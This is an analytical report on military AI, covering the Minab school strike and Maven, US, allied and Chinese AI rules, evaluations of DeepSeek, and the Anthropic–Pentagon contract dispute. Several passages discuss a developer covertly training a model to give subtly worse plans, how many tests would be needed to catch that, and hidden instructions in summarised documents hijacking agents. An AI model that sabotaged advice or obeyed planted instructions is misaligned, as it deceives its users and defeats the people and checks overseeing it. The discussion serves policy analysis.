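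The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), which is responsible for the region, publicly confirmed the use of AI. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes the military's phrase "a variety of advanced AI tools". Cooper said these tools helped his staff search large amounts of data in seconds.

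The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is less certain. Albergotti, relying on former officials and people familiar with the campaign, describes Claude as a tool inside Maven that scans and summarises documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing earlier press reports, credits Claude with a larger role within Maven, suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Pentagon was in a contract dispute with Anthropic at the time.

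These descriptions imply different risks, since a model that proposes targets can add a civilian site to a list, while one that only summarises can do harm by leaving something out. Suppose an officer asks for a summary of 40 documents about a naval base, and one of them mentions a school inside the old perimeter. If the summary omits that line, the officer approves a strike without knowing there was anything to check. Both descriptions could also be right, because Maven might use Claude's summaries to produce its suggestions. Only a record of what Claude received and returned could show how much the targets depended on Claude.

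### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a UN panel, later counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian state media had reported a higher toll.

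The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, takes these dates from Amnesty International's study of satellite images.

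President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had struck the school, but offered no evidence. ProPublica reports that the next day the open-source investigators of Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The United States was the only party to the war known to have such missiles. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that by then an initial American military inquiry had already found that American forces were probably responsible. On 19 May Cooper said that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, which is the closest thing to an official confirmation. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) notes that the military has not formally acknowledged responsibility.

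On 17 September, the UN mission reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In *UN Report*, written for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, Anzalone (2026) summarises this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted the school building. That wording could mislead, because the mission reasoned that American forces meant to hit the building but were reckless about whether it was civilian. The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence", but it did not find that American forces knew children were inside.

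"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof at a criminal trial, and the mission worked without American cooperation. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no answer. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The United States denies carrying out that strike.

### Whether old data explains the strike

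The most common explanation is that Centcom used an out-of-date record. In March, two people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told CNN that Centcom had created the target coordinates from outdated information (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). The mission also cited civil society organisations that considered this the most likely cause.

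The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, later reported that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting its record in the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. A replacement is years late, although the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing weaknesses in 2020.

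Old images alone cannot explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall between the school and the base was there by 2016, so if both dates are right, the image showed the building outside the base's perimeter. Someone either missed this or saw it and did not change the label. The 2019 note suggests that at least one analyst recognised the change at the time. The school also had a website, and Albergotti reports that even a search of Iranian business listings would have found the school.

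Some sources describe a further failure just before the attack. A letter that several senators sent on 13 July cites reports that the system had displayed warnings that the intelligence was old, and that officers ignored them for "expediency", although the administration had spent weeks planning the war (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Egypt Independent, carrying a CNN report, attributes a similar claim to unnamed sources. Nobody has confirmed it officially. If it is true, stale data explains the wrong label, but the strike went ahead because people chose to ignore a warning that the label might be wrong.

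American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it ordered vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting before the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Amnesty International argues that relying on such old information would seriously violate the duty to take precautions.

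### Whether AI had any part in it

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven or another AI system had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Centcom declined to comment on AI's role in the strike because of the pending investigation, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

Albergotti's sources blame people. They say the base was a "deliberate target", which analysts had selected long before from satellite images and other intelligence, and that it probably came from a list Centcom had kept for decades. AI at that time mainly helped with unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the list again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed wrong, they would normally have requested a software comparison of images of the site from different years, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

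Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in more information than a team of analysts. That is true only if the software has access to the right information. It might well have found the school by comparing recent images or searching Iranian websites, but it would have repeated the old label if it took its labels from the official target database. His sources are also mostly unnamed, and some may have had reason to defend the technology or their own role in the process. His conclusion that the early suspicions of AI "turned out to be wrong" is stronger than this evidence allows.

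Maven might also have contributed indirectly. Even if an analyst first listed the site years ago, the software might have moved it up the list or presented it in a way that discouraged further checks. Lawfare considers bad data the likely cause and adds that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and more widely. On this view, AI and people may share the blame. But the same outdated record could have led to a missile strike on the school without any AI, so the general danger does not show that AI contributed in this case.

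On 23 October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that AI had helped with targeting and that a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and no official finding had established what part, if any, Maven or Claude had played.

Congress took up the wider problem at a hearing in Washington on 16 September, the day before the UN mission published its findings. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Critics warned that software could propose targets faster than people could verify them. The experiments on deference give some support to this concern. It fits Lavender's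 20-second reviews better than Minab, where analysts had years to correct the record and planners had weeks to check it. Speed could still have mattered at Minab if the target list had grown too long to vet fully in those weeks.

Centcom has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Some targeting experts hope that software will compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This could have caught the error at Minab. It would work less well for a school in a tent or a clinic in a private house, which may not be on any map. Unless the military had another way to find such places, a check meant to correct old data would protect civilians better in well-mapped towns than in poor or displaced communities.

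### Bias, error or policy

If the officers in the reports on Lavender told the truth, the army used the software to carry out a deliberate policy. Commanders accepted a known rate of mistakes, allowed a set number of civilian deaths and approved a check too short to find most false positives. The reports also describe ordinary errors, such as confusing two people with the same name. The check treated men and women differently, which is direct evidence of bias.

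The evidence of bias in the scores is weaker. The reported training data and proxies could easily have produced more false positives among police officers, relatives of militants and people with second-hand phones. But nobody has published error rates for different groups, and the overall rate of 10% is consistent with large differences between them or none.

Minab looks most like an ordinary record error that an organisation failed to correct for years. If officers did bypass warnings, someone also deliberately accepted the risk. Neither would show bias, since one wrong label cannot establish a systematic pattern, but such a pattern is possible. The retired general Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a profession while the military concentrated on counterterrorism for two decades. Records of fixed sites in some countries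 may therefore have received less attention than those in others, which would expose people living near the neglected sites to more mistakes.

For Gaza, the most useful record would be Lavender's score for each person on the date of a strike, along with the threshold then in force. Time stamps would show how long reviewers kept each file open, though an officer could have studied the evidence elsewhere. The written casualty limits would show whether they were general permissions, as the officers said, or whether commanders decided each strike separately. Investigators would also need the original sample of several hundred names and the checkers' definition of an operative, so that independent analysts could judge the same people again and compare the errors by sex, occupation and neighbourhood.

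For Minab, the target database should show who last changed the school's entry and when. Maven's logs could show whether the site came from the old list or the software suggested it, how high the system ranked it, and which warnings appeared on the screen. If Claude summarised any documents about the site, investigators could compare its summary with the originals. Some of this work had stalled by July, when CNN reported (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*) that military leaders had not ordered the third stage of a standard damage assessment, although the first two stages had pointed to American responsibility within a week.

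Neither case can show how often such mistakes happen, because journalists and investigators look hardest at strikes that killed many civilians. To estimate the rate in the Iran campaign, investigators would have to check a random sample of all targets. If they examined 300 and found no civilian sites, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that over 3,000 targets were hit in the first days, so even a rate just under 1% could mean about 30 strikes on civilian sites.

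## Government documents that set the values of military AI

Governments publish many of the rules under which they buy and permit military AI, although most records of how armies used it in Gaza and Iran are secret. The published rules show which values officials want in these systems and which biases they worry about.

### American rules from 2020 to 2026

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. Under the heading "equitable", it committed to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". The Defense Innovation Board, the outside advisers who drafted the principles, had written "avoid" where the department wrote "minimize". The principle does not define bias or set an acceptable error rate. The five principles cover combat as well as office work, according to the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*. The deputy secretary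 reaffirmed them in a Department of Defense memorandum (2021).

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. One of its seven leading projects covers decision support, with AI agents to be developed for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The word "bias" does not appear in the memorandum, but Hegseth bans models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". He also requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

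Hegseth gave officials 90 days, until 9 April, to create benchmarks for model objectivity and make them a primary criterion in purchasing. He gave them 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, a clause that Anthropic resisted.

The 2020 principle is about unintended errors, such as those from skewed data, while Hegseth is concerned with what developers build in on purpose. The two can conflict. Suppose engineers raise the alert threshold in the invented district where families share phones, until its false-positive rate matches the rest of the region. The number of civilians wrongly flagged falls from 588 to 196, but the system finds 300 fighters instead of 360. This is a reasonable step against unintended bias under the 2020 principle. An official could call it either social ideology or a correction that makes the alerts more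 truthful under the 2026 memorandum, and Hegseth gives no test for telling the two apart.

He does not withdraw the 2020 principles by name. He orders the department's digital and AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the memorandum, so the principles may survive with a narrower meaning.

Hegseth's list of "blockers" that the strategy is meant to eliminate covers data sharing, security approvals, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. Defense One (2026) also counts responsible AI and ethical considerations among them, but Hegseth deals with responsible AI under a separate heading. For bias, the inclusion of testing may matter more than the language about ideology, because a new board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. That could include a requirement to compare error rates across groups.

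Hegseth also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this another primary purchasing criterion. An integrator would have a month to install a model, repeat the name-swap test and check the false alarms in each district. Hegseth accepts this trade-off, writing that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### The exemption for national security systems

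Hegseth's language resembles that of *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them not to slant their answers towards "dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, but none involves mistaking a civilian for a fighter.

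Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can comply by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results, so a judgment that would break the rule if hidden may be acceptable once disclosed.

Military departments count as agencies under the order, but Trump told the White House budget office to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. The office's director exempted all such systems in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) and only encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Federal law defines national security systems to include those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces, but not those used for routine administration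 such as payroll. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty therefore applies to a chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about their pay, but not to one that summarises intelligence for a strike.

Hegseth partly closed this gap a month later with a ban on ideological tuning that covers every model the department uses. But he left out the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty, the part of Trump's order that would help most in targeting.

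Vought's guidance is also more specific than Hegseth's memorandum about what a buyer should ask for. Vendors must provide their usage policy, summary documents about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can also request details of any changes an integrator made and the results of bias tests, such as a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics. Buyers of exempt systems do not have to request any of this information. In Lawfare, Merve Hickok objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies weak scrutiny to existing contracts.

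### What remains without the developer's values

The phrase "ideological tuning" suggests that a model returns to a neutral state once the developer's preferences are removed. Some preferences can be removed. If a model refuses a lawful request to plan an attack on a radar station, or distorts facts about an enemy to avoid giving offence, removing that behaviour will make it more useful to officers.

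An "any lawful use" clause in a contract changes what the military may ask of a model but not how the model was trained, so the model may still refuse a request that the contract permits. Nor would the clause remove trained-in bias. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe a plan to bring commercial models such as xAI's Grok onto the US defence department's classified and unclassified networks. Finke and Casper measured favouritism towards xAI in that company's models, which such a clause would leave in place.

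Further training can change a model's behaviour, but somebody has to choose the examples of better answers that it requires. Suppose military trainers compare 1,000 pairs of plans for seizing a bridge, and choose the faster plan whenever it would kill fewer than five civilians. The model learns that trade-off. If the trainers express no preference, the model still ranks the plans by whatever standard it learned in earlier training.

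Truthfulness cannot provide that standard. An objectivity benchmark could detect when a model misreports the number of tanks at a base, but it could not show whether a model that recommends force in 60% of crises is more objective than one that recommends it in 40%, because a recommendation is not a statement of fact. The law does not provide the standard either, because it leaves commanders to judge how much civilian harm is excessive. Hegseth favours speed and lethality in his own memorandum, and these are also values. Removing a developer's limits lets the state and its integrator make more of the choices, but the rest of the developer's training remains in place.

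### Allied promises and their enforcement

America's allies have adopted wording close to the 2020 principle. In NATO's 2021 AI strategy, members promise proactive steps to minimise "any unintended bias" in AI applications and datasets. The British defence ministry's 2022 policy, Ambitious, Safe, Responsible, requires the people in charge of a system to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended biases and harms. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Its endorsers agree that states should take steps to minimise unintended bias, but none of the three texts covers deliberate bias.

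No outside body can enforce any of these promises. NATO created a review board in 2022 to turn its principles into practical standards, but each member still decides what its own forces use. The Political Declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. Britain went furthest in 2024, when its Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI to its staff. The directive gives the principles some force inside the ministry, but the ministry judges its own compliance.

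Even a binding rule shows only what staff are supposed to do. American rules required regular reviews of target records, yet the school in Minab still had its old label in them. Israeli officers described only brief checks of the people Lavender marked, whatever their instructions required. A waiver from Hegseth's board would cancel the effect of a testing rule without changing its text. Part of the American strategy is in a classified annex. To find out whether a promise had reduced bias, an auditor would need the signed contracts, the waivers and the test results for each group.

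### Chinese rules and the army's use of Chinese models

China's rules for generative AI openly require political values. Under Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers and users must adhere to the "core socialist values", twelve values that the Communist Party promotes, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They must not incite subversion of state power, damage the national image or undermine national unity. The article also forbids promoting ethnic hatred, so it covers one familiar kind of bias. Its political requirements, however, oblige Chinese developers to give their models a preference that American officials would call a defect.

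The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* probably do not apply directly to military systems. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. It does not name the armed forces, but an army's internal planning tool fits the description. The required values could still reach the army indirectly. DeepSeek must make its models comply because it offers them to the Chinese public, and a military contractor that builds on the same models inherits any of those values that remain in them.

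Purchasing notices show that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants such tools. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices over six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025). The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles. The PLA was interested in AI for command and targeting before DeepSeek became famous. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 to study the army's ambitions in these fields.

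A purchasing notice shows what a unit asked for, but not whether a contractor delivered a working system or a commander relied on it. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters could not verify all the tenders and that neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese defence ministry answered its questions. Cheung and Lau also report that some Chinese military experts warn that DeepSeek's V3 model can produce unstable or high-risk tactical outputs, such as "over-aggressive target assignments". That warning is consistent with the updated benchmark from CSIS and Scale AI, which placed DeepSeek V3 among the more escalatory models.

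Political training of AI models could also mislead the state that requires it. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) warns that the PLA's intelligence may become less objective if its analysts use models built to conform to party ideology. For example, if an officer asked how people in Taiwan would respond to a blockade, a model trained to affirm national unity might underestimate their resistance.

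Chinese military researchers have also used American models. In 2024 a team that included members of the PLA's Academy of Military Science described an intelligence model they had built on Meta's Llama, so they too started from a foreign developer's choices.

### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

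*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. The test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, and NIST called the results preliminary, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the models on its own copies of their weights, so filters on DeepSeek's website cannot explain the answers. A buyer who installed the same models on a closed military network would get the same tendencies.

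CAISI had an interest in the result. Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented its findings as proof that "American AI dominates". He said his department would ensure continued American leadership in AI. The narrative test looked only for Chinese state positions, so an American model could have repeated the US government's position on every subject without raising its score.

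The measured gap may still be real. *Analysis of LLM Bias*, an academic comparison of Chinese propaganda and anti-US sentiment in DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and an OpenAI model, also found significant differences between the two. But to find out which country's models are more biased toward their own government, researchers would need to test them with a matching set of questions about American narratives.

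CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with an expanded set of questions. Its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI cautions that these scores are not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report. These figures describe models from 2025. CAISI's more recent work has concentrated on capability and security, and neither its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) nor its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a score for state narratives.

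In the DeepSeek evaluation, agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. This result may matter more to an army, because an enemy could steer a system's advice, whatever values the developer had built in, by hiding such an instruction in a document the system was due to summarise.

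### Buying a system built to another state's rules

Many states cannot train a large model, so they will buy one that a developer has already shaped to another state's rules. For example, a small coastal state that disputes a reef with China might buy a planning assistant built on a Chinese model. An officer who asks it for a summary of a collision near the reef will notice if it calls the reef Chinese territory, but may not notice if it omits two earlier rammings by Chinese ships or puts a protest note ahead of a naval patrol in its list of options.

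The buyer could try to train the slant out, but in tests by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* project, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them. Refusals are easier to remove. CAISI notes in its GLM-5.2 assessment that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. The buyer might therefore remove the refusals, see the model answer every question, and wrongly conclude that the seller's values were gone.

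American systems can contain legal assumptions that a foreign buyer does not share. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual allows attacks on some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort, an interpretation that many other states reject. A model trained on American doctrine might propose bombing an oil refinery that the buyer's lawyers would rule out. The phrase "any lawful use" also does not specify whose law applies. The United States has not ratified Protocol I, which binds almost all of its NATO allies. NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, so its lawyers need to know which state's legal assumptions the software contains.

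Vought's guidance lets American agencies ask a vendor about training done abroad and about any changes made to comply with another government's rules. Other states could ask the same question. If the British government did, an American developer would have to list the changes it had made to satisfy Trump's order. Its answer would cover only deliberate changes, not a slant that came from the training data. An integrator or reseller might not know the answer, since Vought acknowledges that information is generally easier to get closer to the original developer.

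Buyers have to test a system in the languages their staff use and on the disputes they face. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an audit that put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details, which a test only in English would have missed.

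The coastal state could give the assistant the reef collision scenario 200 times with a Chinese ship and 200 times with an identical ship from an invented country of equal strength. If the assistant recommended a patrol in 30% of the Chinese cases and 55% of the others, the state would have found a bias that probably would not appear in any vendor's document. The state could also agree to pay only if the gap on this test was small, which would give the seller a reason to look for the bias before delivery.

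## Court and contract records from the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Armies and developers usually keep their contracts private, but two lawsuits over the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made emails, negotiating positions and sworn descriptions of the technology public. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. Lin decided the case without a trial, on undisputed facts, but a fact can be undisputed simply because the other side offered no evidence against it. Much of her description of Claude comes from sworn statements by Anthropic's own staff that the government did not rebut, which are weaker evidence than an independent audit.

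### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon was using it that year "in connection with various military operations", according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

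Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. Judge Lin's order lists foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection among the permitted activities. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A decision-support system that recommends a target to an officer does not obviously fall under either ban, so the policy probably allowed most targeting support.

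In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The January 2026 memorandum then made the Pentagon's demand a rule for every AI contract.

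### Training, automatic safeguards and contract terms

Lin describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude, only some of which exist on the government version.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably | Anthropic trains these models too, and tailors them to national security users |
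| Automatic safeguards | They detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene | They record a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | The standard restrictions apply | Fewer restrictions apply, but always the two bans |

Lin did not specify how the training of the two versions differs. Training matters most for embedded values because its effects stay in the model wherever a customer runs it.

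She found that the usage policy for Pentagon work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Suppose an analyst asked Claude Gov to search the messages of a million Americans. The policy would forbid the request but could not stop the model from answering it. If the model answered, the Pentagon would have broken its agreement, and Anthropic would find out only if somebody told it. Its remedy would then be to complain, sue or end the contract.

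### The ultimatum and the designations

Amodei met Secretary Hegseth on 24 February 2026. According to an undisputed account by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not describe the model as unsafe or insecure. But he demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

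Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then posted a directive for his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work unrelated to the military. The campaign against Iran began the following morning, with Claude reportedly still in use.

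Michael completed a four-page risk memo on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth made two designations, each under a different law. Anthropic (2026) explains in its brief to the appeals court that one rests on section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces and the other on section 4713 of the title on public contracts. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

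### The Pentagon's case

Michael's central argument was that a developer's policy preferences are built into the model. An army cannot read those preferences in a model's parameters and remove them as it could a contract clause. His memo warned that Claude was a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". Government lawyers later narrowed the claim to a fear that Anthropic might secretly change a new model before delivery so that it followed the company's own moral and policy judgments, whatever the contract allowed.

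If Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" term while its staff still believed Claude should not help with autonomous weapons, they could have trained the next version to answer such requests with slightly worse plans. An officer who received one of these plans would have had no refusal to report and probably no reason to suspect anything.

The risk would also return with each new version. A deployed model does not change, but every upgrade reflects new training choices by the developer, and the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release. Bot Mutiny's news report *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court on the need for upgrades: the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

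The objection to a private veto would apply even if engineers could read every preference in the model, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not a company's executives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. If his account is accurate, an officer under attack might have had to wait for the company to answer. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses.

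Michael also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic put into the record link the episode to Palantir and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the executive's questioning as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

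The government weakened its case by conceding that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. At the oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that description also fits any model that replaces Claude. The best reply is that Anthropic had objected to two uses, and so had a motive for tampering that a more willing supplier might lack. But a developer that planned to tamper would do better to sign the contract and say nothing, since after an open refusal the buyer knows what to look for.

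### Anthropic's case

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people before anyone noticed it. In an email of 15 January he wrote that the company based its limits on its understanding of "how these particular models behave", and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. Anthropic's view deserves serious consideration because a developer knows things about its model's failures that a buyer does not.

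Concerns about reliability explain Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare better than its ban on surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, which is a technical fault. But it also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more capable model would strengthen that objection because it could be used to watch more people. Anthropic also stated that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The bans in the terms of use therefore reflected both concerns about the product and the company's own values.

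The terms were at least known to the Pentagon, which had worked under them for about two years and had granted its clearances while they were in force. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted different terms. Heck said under oath that Anthropic had never sought a role in approving operations, and that it had offered contract wording that disclaimed any right to control or veto the Pentagon's lawful operational decisions. Heck's statement is hard to reconcile with Michael's account of the December meeting, unless Anthropic's position changed or a remark about exceptions to the bans came across as a broader demand.

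Anthropic's strongest technical point is that its role ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot then alter the model, shut it down or see the prompts. Michael swore on 17 March that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

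For new versions, Anthropic relied on the tests that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers run on each model before anyone uses it operationally. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that they were inadequate. That lack of evidence settles the point in court, but it doesn't prove that testing would catch a deliberate change.

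If a developer trained a model to give bad advice in one of every 1,000 realistic situations, testers who tried 500 situations at random would have about a 61% chance of finding no bad advice. They would need to try about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, and they would still have to recognise the bad advice as tampering rather than an ordinary mistake. The Pentagon's worry about new versions is therefore technically reasonable, but it applies to every developer.

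### Two rulings under two laws

Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the second designation was made under a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which gives an excluded company 60 days to seek review in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Congress gave that court sole authority over such cases. Anthropic could take its other claims to an ordinary federal court, and it chose the one in northern California. The two courts ruled within a month of each other.

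| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act (section 4713) |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Covert sabotage or subversion | Manipulating a product to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Was late notice acceptable? | No | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No |
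| Result | Set the designation aside | Left the exclusion in place |

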